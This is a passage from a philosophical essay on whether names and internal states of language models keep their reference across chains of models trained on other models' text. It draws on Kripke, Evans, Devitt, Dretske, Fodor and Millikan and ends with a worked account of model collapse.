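So an unbroken series of good intentions isn't enough. In a reply from a 1974 discussion, which Noonan quotes, Kripke distinguishes what a name refers to from what a speaker is using it to talk about on some occasion. Sailors standing on the island want to talk about the island. If a whole community gets into the habit of using the name that way, the habit becomes a new general intention that overrides the old one, and we should stop tracing the chain at that point. Kripke admitted this was vague.

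Sainsbury denies that names change their bearers. He thinks Polo tried to join the sailors' practice and failed, and the result was a new name with the same spelling. On this view, the two uses of "Madagascar" are different names, just as the "David" in "David Hume" and the "David" in "David Kaplan" are. For someone reading a model's text, this is mostly a matter of how to count names, because a reader who takes "Madagascar" to refer to the mainland will be misled whether the old name has changed its bearer or a new one has replaced it.

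A language model's mistake could easily lead to a change in reference, as Polo's did. Suppose that Heron Loop is a boardwalk at the north end of a lake, and that after several generations of models have garbled the description, one writes a walking guide that calls it a path along the south shore. Walkers using the guide find a path there and start calling it Heron Loop, and eventually somebody puts up a sign. The model's mistake made the change possible, but the change happened because people applied the name to an actual path they had found. If they hadn't, the name would still refer to the boardwalk and the guide would just be wrong about where it is.

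Michaelson would be more cautious about that last step. He argues that later events can settle whether someone who used a name was making a mistake or unintentionally giving the name to something new. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" counts as the first instance of scat only because a style of singing grew out of it. Similarly, Polo or Dias counts as having named the island only because people later used the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions around it. Michaelson leans towards Dias, because Polo had no way of thinking about that particular island. If he is right that the future can matter, what some of a model's words refer to would depend partly on what readers did next, so examining the model or its training data could not completely settle it.

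Michaelson admits that this result is odd, and one case is awkward for it. Suppose someone moves a sleeping hermit from Madagascar to an exact duplicate of it on Twin Earth. Most philosophers think that when he wakes up and says "Madagascar", he is still talking about the old island, and will be for quite some time. Michaelson's preferred answer is that a single use of a name can belong to both an old practice and a new one. That seems a sensible description of the walkers' first week on the south shore.

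### Sources of information and grounding events

Evans thought that Kripke had put the causal connection in the wrong place. It should run from the thing itself to the information people associate with its name, not from a naming ceremony to today's use of the name. When that information comes from several things, the name refers to its *dominant* source. Most of what we believe about Madagascar comes from people's dealings with the island, so the name refers to the island.

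This differs from the description theory because a source need not fit the information that comes from it. The University of Washington's *Evans*, a set of lecture notes, gives a case where fit is not enough. Tom believes that the oldest living European is Norwegian, but that person is actually Giuseppe, an Italian whom Tom has never come across. Giuseppe fits Tom's description, but Tom has no beliefs about him, because nothing about Giuseppe caused any of Tom's beliefs.

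The difference between source and fit matters for copied text. If a model changes the date of an event in a person's life from 1923 to 1932, the statement becomes false, but that person is still its source. On Evans's theory, ordinary garbling therefore does little harm to reference. The harm comes when information from one source gets attached to another source's name, or when a model makes up so much that hardly anything comes from a real source.

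In Michaelson's account, Devitt's defence of the causal theory relies on uses of a name in the presence of things. A name's first grounding fixes its reference, and later uses reinforce that reference if the thoughts behind them all concern the same object. When Dias called out that he had found Madagascar, one thought behind his words came with the name and concerned the mainland, while another came from seeing the island. Such a use works against the old reference. If enough people use the name this way, its reference becomes unsettled for a time and then shifts. On this view, Polo could not have contributed to the shift, since he had never seen the island and had no other way to think about it.

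An invented example shows how much these accounts can disagree. Ida Maren builds organs. Nine reporters meet her, and each publishes 20 statements about her. A tenth reporter meets her cousin Clara, a beekeeper, mistakes her for Ida, and publishes 20 statements about "Ida Maren" and her bees. Nobody else writes about either woman. The first model learns the name from these 200 statements, 90 percent of which come from Ida and 10 percent from Clara. Each later model learns from 200 statements that the previous model wrote. The developers want text about farming, so they select statements in a way that makes one about bees three times as likely as one about organs to enter the next training set. The odds that a statement comes from Ida rather than Clara therefore fall from 9:1 to 3:1, then 1:1, 1:3 and finally 1:9.

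| Generation | Statements from Ida | Statements from Clara | Kripke: the name refers to | Evans: the name refers to | Devitt: the name refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 20 | Ida | Ida | Ida |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | Ida | Ida | Ida |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | Ida | unsettled | Ida |
| 4 | 50 | 150 | Ida | Clara | Ida |
| 5 | 20 | 180 | Ida | Clara | Ida |

Kripke would say the name refers to Ida throughout. Her parents gave it to her, all ten reporters meant to use it for her, and the models got it from them. Most of what the fifth model prints about Ida Maren is false, like the popular belief that Peano discovered the axioms named after him. Kripke allows that a new communal habit can change what a name refers to, but nobody is in the habit of using this name to talk about Clara.

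On Evans's 1973 account, the name has come to refer to Clara by the fourth generation, at least if we measure dominance by counting statements. So "Ida Maren keeps bees", which was false when the tenth reporter wrote it, is true when the fourth model prints it. A check that only compared the models' sentences with the facts about Ida would show falling accuracy, even though on this theory the name now refers to Clara.

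Devitt would probably agree with Kripke, but for a different reason. For him, reference depends on grounding events, and there were nine with Ida and one, by mistake, with Clara. However many statements about bees the models print, they add no groundings, because printing them involves no contact with either woman. The count would change if beekeepers who had read the fifth model's text visited Clara and called her Ida Maren to her face.

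The table makes Evans's theory look more exact than it is. According to Noonan, which source is dominant depends on how users of the name would react if they learned the whole story. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village for good. Many years later a hermit settles nearby, and some of the old villagers mistake him for Turnip. If the younger villagers learn the truth after the old people have died, they may say "then the hermit isn't Turnip after all", or they may go on calling the hermit Turnip. Their response depends on how much they learned about the youth from their elders and how important that information is to them. A few facts about Ida that people cared about might therefore outweigh any number of facts about bees.

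Noonan thinks that this appeal to reactions undermines the theory. If reactions settle which source is dominant, they can equally settle which descriptions are dominant, and the dominant source will always be the one that fits those descriptions. Evans would then have a sophisticated description theory. Michaelson complains that both Evans and Devitt need a voting scheme but don't supply one. Devitt's theory, for example, needs a rule for how far to discount old uses of a name and how much extra weight to give to uses by people who can see the thing. These gaps are worse for models than for people, because a model can repeat one statement a million times. If repetitions count, whoever runs the most models can change what a name refers to. Devitt has the better answer to this problem, since repetitions by models that have never perceived anyone add no grounding events.

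Kripke's answer works neatly in this example only because just one woman was ever called Ida Maren. Suppose instead that two women have that name, an organ builder and a beekeeper, each with her own parents, friends and reporters, and that a model merges them into one person. Kripke requires a borrower to mean by a name what the person he heard it from meant. This assumes that he heard it from one person, or at least that everyone he heard it from meant the same woman. Here the model gets the name through two chains, one from each woman. We can perhaps still say which chain the name belongs to when the model copies a sentence about organs, but not when it writes that Ida Maren gave up organs for bees. Evans could pick out a dominant source if there is one, and Devitt could say that the reference is divided between the two women. Michaelson sets aside cases in which a speaker has confused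 two bearers of a name, including the question of whether the speaker can still pass on the ability to think about either of them. A second model that learned from the merged text would be learning from such a speaker, and it couldn't separate the two women unless the text still contained clues. This kind of merging seems a more serious threat to reference than a long chain, and it mainly affects obscure people, because there is little text to tell them apart.

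### A practice with no producers

In his later work, published in 1982, Evans divided the users of a name into two groups. Producers have dealings with the name's bearer, can recognise her, and add new information to the practice of using her name. Consumers know of her only through that practice and rely on the producers for what they say about her. An organ builder's friends are producers, and someone who reads about her in a newspaper is a consumer.

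Grindrod argues that language models are only consumers of names. They have taken in the information that goes with a name, as they show when they answer questions about its bearer and rephrase or expand their answers, but they never deal with the bearer. Evans still required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that Michaelson's idea about later events could help settle which of several people with the same name a model is referring to.

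In a lineage without fresh data, every later user of a name is a consumer. The name can still refer, just as "Aristotle" still refers to the man his contemporaries dealt with and named, even though everyone who uses the name now is a consumer. A practice can outlive its producers and keep the referent they gave it, but its members can no longer learn anything new about that referent from the producers or correct a mistake by checking the referent itself. Grindrod adds that influential consumers can change a practice, as an ancient historian might have done by spreading a falsehood about Aristotle, and that a model with enough influence could do the same. Such a falsehood changes what people believe about Aristotle, but it is much less clear that it changes whom they are talking about.

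Evans and Sainsbury disagree about whether consumers of a name still refer to its bearer after forgetting nearly everything about him. Evans described a man who joins a pub conversation about someone called Louis, who is Louis XIII of France. At the time, the man's questions are about the king. Years later he has forgotten the conversation and vaguely thinks that Louis was a basketball player. Evans saw no point in saying that the man is still talking about Louis XIII just because a causal chain connects him to the pub. He thought this treated reference as a magic trick that a speaker can never lose once he has learned it. Sainsbury replies that the man still refers to the king and merely doesn't know it. When models train on one another's text, a lineage of models may lose or replace all its information about a person with a rare name. If Evans is right, the lineage then no longer refers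 to that person. If Sainsbury is right, it still does, even without that information.

A practice without producers may have more trouble with words for kinds of thing. Putnam doubted that we could use "elm" as we do if nobody could recognise elms. A lineage of models could rely on earlier experts, much as our use of "Aristotle" relies on his contemporaries, but only if the division of linguistic labour can extend across time, which Putnam only suggested. There are still botanists, though, and a botanist who checks a model's sentence about elms against a tree provides a new grounding event.

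Luke's mistake about Peano shows why it matters whether such people are around. The one sentence Luke has read about Peano describes Gödel's proof, so its information comes from Gödel. Evans's 1973 account, applied to Luke alone, would make his word "Peano" refer to Gödel. Evans can avoid this by counting the whole community's information, most of which comes from Peano. But in a lineage of models that has no contact with people, Luke's sentence might be the only one about Peano to survive. If that lineage counts as its own community, its dominant source for "Peano" would then be Gödel.

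Noonan reports Burgess's explanation of why the reference of "Madagascar" moved but that of the name in Kripke's Gödel story did not. Later users of "Madagascar" were acquainted with the island, directly or through others. No model in the lineage is acquainted with Gödel, so on this explanation "Peano" would still refer to Peano. Noonan objects that acquaintance can't be the whole difference, since people can also fix a name's reference by description. He thinks an ignorant speaker's word keeps its old bearer because the speaker belongs to a continuing community whose members mean to conform to one another's usage. On that view, "Peano" could stop referring to Peano in an isolated lineage. But if people still read, argue with and correct a lineage's text, that lineage is part of the same community as Luke, and its "Peano" refers to Peano even if Luke's sentence is all it has left.

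## Theories that tie content to information and function

A model's word "Paris" may borrow its reference from people who knew the city, but nobody has ever used the model's internal states to name anything, so what those states represent needs another explanation. The same is true of patterns of firing neurons in the brain. Many philosophers of mind think that a state gets its content, meaning what it represents, from what causes it, what it is for, or both.

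An invented case helps to compare these theories. A teacher model writes thousands of sentences about where cities are, and a student model learns geography only from those sentences. After training, one number inside the student is high when the student processes the name of a northern city and low when it processes the name of a southern one. The teacher's text puts Paris south of Montreal, perhaps because Paris has milder winters, although Paris is more than three degrees further north. As a result, the student's number for Paris is lower than its number for Montreal. Each theory has to settle whether the number for Paris misrepresents the city or accurately represents the teacher's text.

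### What a signal carries

Fred Dretske's theory starts from signals like the reading on a fuel gauge. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, says that a signal r carries the information that s is F just when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. The gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The connection also has to be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be at the same temperature.

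Dretske requires a probability of 1 partly because of copying. He accepts what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If the requirement were only 0.9, two links with a probability of 0.91 each would meet it, but the probability across the whole chain could be as low as about 0.83, so C could fail to carry the information that A even though each link met the requirement. Dretske answers the objection that nothing is ever certain by pointing out that we always hold some background conditions fixed, such as that the spring in a voltmeter has not gone slack.

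Information of this kind can be nested. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing, and also that somebody is pressing the button. So if the teacher never got a latitude wrong and the student copied perfectly, the student's number would carry information about both the text and the cities, and Dretske's definition would give no reason to choose between them. But this teacher makes mistakes, and unless we treat them as breakdowns in the background conditions, the student's number carries information only about the text, even for cities the teacher placed correctly.

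In *Probability and information*, a reply to Dretske, Suppes finds this unrealistic. Real particle counters miss some particles and register others that aren't there, yet nobody concludes that the experiments are uninformative. Suppes would let information decay along a chain of copies, as we expect it to. On his view, the student's number carries a good deal of information about cities, though usually less than the teacher's text did. This notion of information is close to what the first section called tracking, and it is the more useful one for language models, since all of them make errors.

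### How a state can be wrong

Neither version of information can serve as content by itself. A state with content has to be capable of being false, but on Dretske's definition, nothing can carry the information that Paris is south of Montreal, because Paris is north of Montreal.

The same trouble affects the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever always causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her state represents whatever causes it, its content is "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. On this theory, whenever the student seemed to be wrong about a city, it would actually be representing something else correctly.

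Dretske's later answer was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of showing how much fuel there is, which is why we can call it wrong. In an animal, a state can acquire its function through learning. As Stich summarises the idea, the state comes to cause a movement because it indicates a certain condition, and from then on its function is to indicate that condition.

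Dretske himself found a difficulty in the case of some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The bacteria's magnets may then have misrepresented where the safe sediment is, or their function may only have been to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did perfectly. In past bacteria, the magnets helped survival by indicating the safe sediment by means of the magnetic field, so their history fits both descriptions.

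The student is in the same position, since its only route to the cities is the teacher's text. Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature escapes the problem if it can keep learning new routes to the same distant thing, because there is then no fixed list of nearer causes that its state could be indicating instead. Suppose the student could also learn latitudes from atlases, ships' logs and tables of sunrise times. The common factor in these sources is the city's position, not anybody's text about it. On this proposal, adding fresh data would both correct the student's errors and help to make the number about cities in the first place.

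That result is attractive but not secure. Philosophers still dispute whether learning new routes solves the problem, and the requirement seems to deny content to the senses animals are born with. Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition.

### Fodor's dependent causes

Jerry Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without functions. His idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out in detail, is that wrong causes depend on right ones. A fox can trigger somebody's dog state only because dogs trigger it. If dogs stopped doing so, foxes would stop too, but foxes could stop without any effect on dogs. A state therefore means X when three conditions hold:

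1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which cause came first.

In the student's case, the positions of cities affect the teacher's text, which affects the student's number. If the teacher's text no longer depended on where cities are, the student's number would still follow the text. But if the number stopped following the text, it would also stop following the cities. The number's dependence on the cities therefore rests on its dependence on the text, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the number is about the text.

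The reasoning that seems to show that a student represents only its teacher also applies to people. If a dog could affect somebody's dog state only through one pattern of light on the retina, the state would be about the pattern, not the dog. Dogs actually affect us through many sights and sounds, and breaking any one of those routes leaves the others intact. There may therefore be no single law on which all the others depend, in which case the state would have no content at all. The same would be true of a student with several teachers. Critics of Fodor offer this as a reason to reject his theory, and I don't think anyone persuaded by their objection can use the theory to show that students represent only their teachers.

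A second objection to Fodor is more relevant to what can go wrong in a lineage. Before anyone could tell jadeite from nephrite, people called both minerals jade. Anything that stopped one mineral from triggering a person's jade state would also have stopped the other. Neither law was more basic, so on Fodor's conditions the state meant neither mineral. For the same reason, it did not mean jade in general. Suppose that after several generations, descriptions of elms and descriptions of beeches trigger exactly the same state in a model. The model's word "elm" might still refer to elms, because on Putnam's account a word's reference can depend on other people who can tell the trees apart. Fodor's conditions don't let the content of an internal state depend on other people in this way, so the state behind the word might have no definite content.

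### Millikan's frogs

Ruth Millikan pays more attention to what uses a representation. In her theory a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger. *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats monkeys' alarm calls in much the same way, locating the truth conditions of a call in the behaviour of the monkeys that respond to it.

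In Millikan's theory, functions come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because hearts exist today partly as a result of past hearts pumping blood. A damaged heart still has that function even if it can't pump, and this is how Millikan allows for misrepresentation.

Millikan's best-known example is the frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Part of its visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that moves the tongue consumes it. The mechanism survived because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when the signal coincided with food. So the signal represents frog food. It doesn't represent a dark speck or a pattern of light on the frog's retina, because neither fed frogs. This account seems to answer Dretske's problem about the bacteria, because they needed sediment without oxygen and magnetic north was no use to them by itself.

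### Two conditions for a language model

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, combine information and function in an account of language models. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world:

- The state stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing.
- A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

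Coelho Mollo and Millière call such a state referentially grounded. They do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything or has a mind.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think models easily meet the first condition, a connection to the world. People's writing carries information about the world they live in, so a model trained on it is indirectly connected to the things they wrote about. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because of what others have told us. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the chain may be long and indirect, so adding one more model should not break it.

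The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards only the right next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case comes from fine-tuning. If the judges who rate a model's answers prefer the more truthful ones, training strengthens the internal states that help produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The model may still get things wrong, as a heart may fail to pump. Grindrod objected that it would be odd for such a minor stage of training to determine whether a model has content, since models are impressive without fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate, since many simple animals have states with content and a system could in principle produce impressive output without any.

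Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can be enough to give a model representations about the world. Their example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board, but it developed internal states that recorded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers altered one of these states to switch a disc from one side to the other, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Tracking the board was an efficient way to predict moves, so training selected states that did it. Similarly, a single situation can be described in many ways, so representing the situation can be more efficient for a model than memorising the descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière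 expect this to happen only in limited areas, because most text isn't constrained by rules as strict as those of a board game.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, what a model's states are about depends on how it was trained. If an untrained model's random starting weights happened to match those of a fully trained one, it would produce the same text, but its states would be about nothing. No training would have selected them for doing anything, so there would be no basis for calling one output a success and another a failure. Even a little fine-tuning would begin to supply that basis. What a state is about therefore can't be determined from the weights alone. A student could end up with the same weights as its teacher and still have states with different content, if its training had selected them for something else.

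Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that any such account is just another description of grounding, connected to other descriptions and not to the world. This is true of the account, but it doesn't count against the grounding it describes. A fuel gauge is connected to a fuel tank even though an explanation of how the gauge works is not.

### The city or the teacher's text

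Each time the student's words departed from the teacher's, training adjusted the weights to bring them closer. (The section on distillation covers how developers measure the difference.) If the student had begun to put Paris north of Montreal, where it actually is, training would have corrected this as an error because the teacher's text said otherwise. Training therefore selected the student's number for helping it match the teacher, whereas evolution selected the frog's signal for helping frogs catch flies. So Millikan's reasoning, which carries the content of the frog's signal past the light to the fly, seems to carry the content of the student's number only as far as the text. I find this the best case for thinking that the nearer cause determines the content, because it relies on the same theory that explains why nearer causes usually don't.

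However, this argument applies to much more than distillation. In pretraining on human text, a model also does better by repeating a common mistake than by avoiding it. The judges in fine-tuning can reward only what they believe to be true, so if they all wrongly think Montreal is further north than Paris, training will select for that answer. Anyone who concludes that the student represents only its teacher's text should also conclude that an ordinary model represents only what people write and what judges believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to resist both conclusions.

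Learning from many people still differs from learning from one model. Human writers make different mistakes about Paris, and much of what their texts have in common is due to where Paris actually is. A model that has to predict all of them may do best by representing the city's actual position, with some allowance for error. One teacher model's mistakes may all come from the same faulty internal map, in which case the most efficient way to predict its sentences is to represent that map. The argument from Othello-GPT therefore supports the view that a model represents whatever lies behind its training text and best explains it, which with a single teacher may be the teacher's own state rather than the world.

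In Othello, for example, if the teacher always follows the rules, a student trained on its games can predict its moves by tracking the real board. But if the teacher consistently fails to flip captured discs along one edge, and chooses later moves as if those discs had not changed sides, the student will predict those moves better by making the same omission. Its internal board will then match the teacher's board rather than the one the rules require.

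If the teacher never made a mistake, the student's training history would not settle whether its states represent the world or the teacher's outputs, because matching either would have brought the same rewards. If the teacher does make mistakes and training rewards the student for copying them, that history favours the teacher's outputs. It is odd, though, that copying a mistake should make the student's states accurate. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty with states that are wrong in the same way every time. Her example is colour. If objects turned out to have no colours, our colour experiences would all be mistaken in a regular way. Similarly, suppose the teacher places every city two degrees too far south and the student copies it. The student seems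 to be wrong about every city, but a theory on which its number represents "latitude according to the teacher" implies that it is right.

### Copying a thermometer into a log

An observer at a weather station reads a thermometer at noon and writes "21" in a log. The entry is about the air temperature, not the thermometer. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the observer has copied it correctly but the log is wrong about the temperature. These judgements are consistent because the log's function is to record the air temperature, and copying the thermometer is how it fulfils that function.

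Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a similar distinction for models. A model's proximate function is to predict the next word, but it may also have an ultimate function that it performs by predicting words, such as describing the world accurately. Millikan allows a new item to derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. Together, these ideas provide a good reply to the argument for the nearer cause. If the process that produced the student exists to make models that are right about cities, the student's number has the function of matching the teacher's text and, through that, of giving latitudes. The number for Paris can then be wrong about the city's latitude even if it faithfully copies the teacher's text.

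But the proviso matters. Suppose the noon readings are instead a technician's record, kept to find out whether the thermometer is faulty. The same "21", with the same causes, is now about the thermometer. Likewise, a company might distil a large model to get cheap and correct answers, while a researcher distils a faulty one in order to study its faults. A function can therefore pass through an intermediary, but doesn't do so merely because there is a causal chain. (When developers build a trained model into a larger system without changing its weights, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the system inherits whatever grounding the model had. That is an easier case than a student that forms new states from a teacher's text.)

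Relying on the developers' purposes conflicts with the aim of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, who wanted to explain content without assuming that anyone already had thoughts with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how an appeal to learning can conflict with the same aim. Suppose a pupil learns to have a certain state when there is a dog, but a fox would also have triggered it throughout the training. If we say that the pupil learned "dog" and not "dog or fox" because the human trainer meant to teach "dog", we are using the trainer's thoughts to explain the pupil's. This is less of a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière than for Dretske. They want to know whether a model's states have content that doesn't depend on somebody interpreting its output, and they accept that the content may have come from other systems that already had it. But relying on the developers' purposes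 still brings back a difficulty from the debate about words, because two teams might build the same model for different purposes.

A reply that relies less on purposes looks at what developers do. Suppose they train ten students on the teacher's text, test all ten against an atlas, and keep the most accurate. This selects for matching the cities, and the mistake about Paris counts against any student that makes it. But a test at the end may have had no influence on how the number came to work. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, an objection to Millikan, shows why this might matter. The kimu are imaginary creatures that enjoy seeing red and climb a hill each morning to do so, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things produce in them represents the absence of predators, although no kimu can detect that absence. Someone who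 relies on the atlas test alone has to accept results of this kind. The reply is much stronger if developers also use the results of checks against the world in training, so that they change the states themselves.

### Whether content can fade

Even if information decays with each generation of models, this does not show that the content of their internal states gradually weakens too. On Kripke's picture, each link in a chain either keeps a name's reference or loses it. On Dretske's strict definition, information doesn't come in degrees either, and it disappears as soon as a link becomes unreliable. Suppes's looser notion does allow gradual decay, but what a state carries information about now is not the same as what it represents. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a student model's number could lose nearly all connection with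 latitude and still have the function of giving it, in which case the number would be about latitude but almost always wrong.

Functions can lapse, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the emu's wings, which evolution once selected for flight but which no longer have that function. On some versions of the theory, only recent selection counts. Suppose developers build each model in a lineage by further training the previous one, so that its internal states carry over. They check the first generation against an atlas, but reward later generations only for agreeing with their predecessors. The number may eventually stop having the function of giving latitudes, and the theory doesn't specify exactly when. For a few generations, there may be no fact about whether the number for Paris is wrong about the city or right about the previous model's text.

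These theories allow content to be indeterminate, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says the importance of indeterminacy as an objection to naturalistic theories of content is hard to exaggerate, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about it are misguided if we treat such theories as scientific explanations. They may be right about frogs, whose behaviour we can explain without choosing between "fly" and "food". Indeterminacy is harder to dismiss for the student model, whose number for Paris could represent either the latitude or what the teacher's text gives as the latitude, because the number is correct on one reading and incorrect on the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that don't match any human concept, in which case neither reading would be quite right.

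Indeterminate content differs from weak content. Saying that a state is 60 percent about Paris would require an additional rule, for instance that the state is about the city to the extent that training rewarded it for matching the city rather than the teacher model. Such a rule might be useful, since a student model's training often mixes a teacher's text with human text and checks against facts. But none of these theories includes one, so the idea that content weakens by degrees remains a suggestion.

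Even if the student's internal number represented only the teacher's text, the student's sentence "Paris is south of Montreal" could still be about Paris. Pepp and Grindrod would agree, because both hold that a word can get its meaning from the language it belongs to. Coelho Mollo and Millière would find this harder to accept, because they derive the meaning of a model's output from the content of its internal states.

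## How repeated training on model outputs loses information

Suppes's view allows information to decay along a chain of copies, and in simple cases we can calculate how fast. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model begins to lose the tails of the original data, which are the things that rarely occur in it. In late collapse, the model converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety.

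### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. The main one, statistical error, comes from learning from a finite sample. A model can't learn about a tree that none of its training texts mention, and any finite set of texts leaves some trees out.

Expressivity error comes from a model's limited capacity. Suppose a forest has two species of tree, each clustered around a different height, and a forester summarises all the heights with a single bell curve. The curve will peak between the two clusters, where there may be hardly any trees, and measuring more trees won't help. If expressivity error were the only kind of error, all the loss would occur in the first generation, because a second bell curve can match the first exactly.

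Approximation error comes from the learning procedure. Even with unlimited data and capacity, training may produce somewhat inaccurate weights because of the objective the developers chose or how the algorithm searches. There are other sources of error too. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of a family of image generators, counts four and shows that truncation alone is enough to make a lineage drift away from the original data.

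Shumailov and colleagues ran the experiment that made the idea famous, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They took OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, which was tiny even then, and fine-tuned it on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model continue each block with 64 more, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, where a score of 34 means that the next token was, on average, as hard to predict as a fair draw from 34 tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations had higher perplexity, though they still learned part of the task. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each generation's data, performance declined only slightly.

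One of the prompts was about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with muddled remarks about Revival architecture. The generation 5 model produced a long list of languages, and the generation 9 model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Over the generations, more of the text was text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, as the later models lost rare content that was in the real data. They also produced a growing amount of text that the first model would never have produced, which introduced rare content that was false.

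Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made this worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it discards unusual text at every step.

### A rare item and a narrowing curve

Suppose that one sentence in every 1,000 of the original text mentions Heron Loop, the boardwalk from an earlier example, and that each generation learns from 1,000 sentences drawn at random from the previous one. Suppose too that the models are otherwise perfect, so that each reproduces exactly the frequencies in its sample. The chance that any one sentence fails to mention Heron Loop is 0.999, so the chance that all 1,000 fail to mention it is

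0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If that happens, the next model gives Heron Loop a probability of zero, and no later model mentions it. Otherwise, the boardwalk could still disappear in the next generation, though the more mentions it got, the lower the risk. The chance that it is gone is about 53 percent after two generations, 73 percent after five and 84 percent after ten. By contrast, something mentioned in one sentence in ten would be missing from a sample of 1,000 less than once in 10⁴⁵ tries.

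Each item keeps its share on average, so sampling isn't biased against rare items. An item can recover from a small share, but once its share reaches zero, it can't return. If the process runs long enough, only one item remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that an item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, which is one in 1,000 for Heron Loop.

With a larger sample of 10,000 sentences, the chance of losing this item in one generation falls to about one in 22,000. But items ten times rarer are still at risk. An item that should appear once on average has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all, however large the sample is.

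Unlike a table of frequencies, a real language model gives some probability to sentences it has never seen. A later model might therefore write that there is a boardwalk at the north end of the lake, even if its training data no longer includes that sentence. But it would be no more likely to write this if the boardwalk existed than if it didn't, so the sentence would no longer carry information about whether there is one.

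The second calculation concerns a quantity, such as people's height. Each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve, using maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. This method slightly underestimates the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, which fits the sample more closely than the true mean does. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that, on average, a sample of n numbers keeps (n − 1)/n of the previous generation's variance, which is 0.99 for a sample of 100. After 100 generations, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, which is again about 0.37.

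This average is higher than what a typical lineage keeps, because a few lineages retain a wide curve by chance. A typical lineage has only about 13 percent of its variance left.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the underestimate on average, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero. This happens because the random errors multiply. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, the average of the two factors is 1, but the variance ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it was. Even with the correction, a typical lineage keeps only about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations. The mean also drifts, because each generation estimates it with a small error and no later generation corrects it. A lineage that modelled people's heights this way would eventually produce almost the same height every time, and that height would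 probably be wrong.

### Why copying cannot add information

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, covers all such chains. Let W be the state of the world, D₀ the original data, M₁ the first model, D₁ its output, and M₂ the model that learns from that output:

W → D₀ → M₁ → D₁ → M₂

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. I(W; X) stands for the mutual information between W and X, which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W, on average. Then

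I(W; M₂) ≤ I(W; D₁) ≤ I(W; M₁) ≤ I(W; D₀).

Information about the world cannot increase at any step. Training makes M₂ from only D₁ and chance, so someone who already has D₁ learns nothing more about the world from M₂. D₁ and M₂ together therefore carry exactly as much information about the world as D₁ alone, so M₂ by itself cannot carry more than D₁. For example, the closure of the Penny Bridge could not affect models that had stopped receiving notices.

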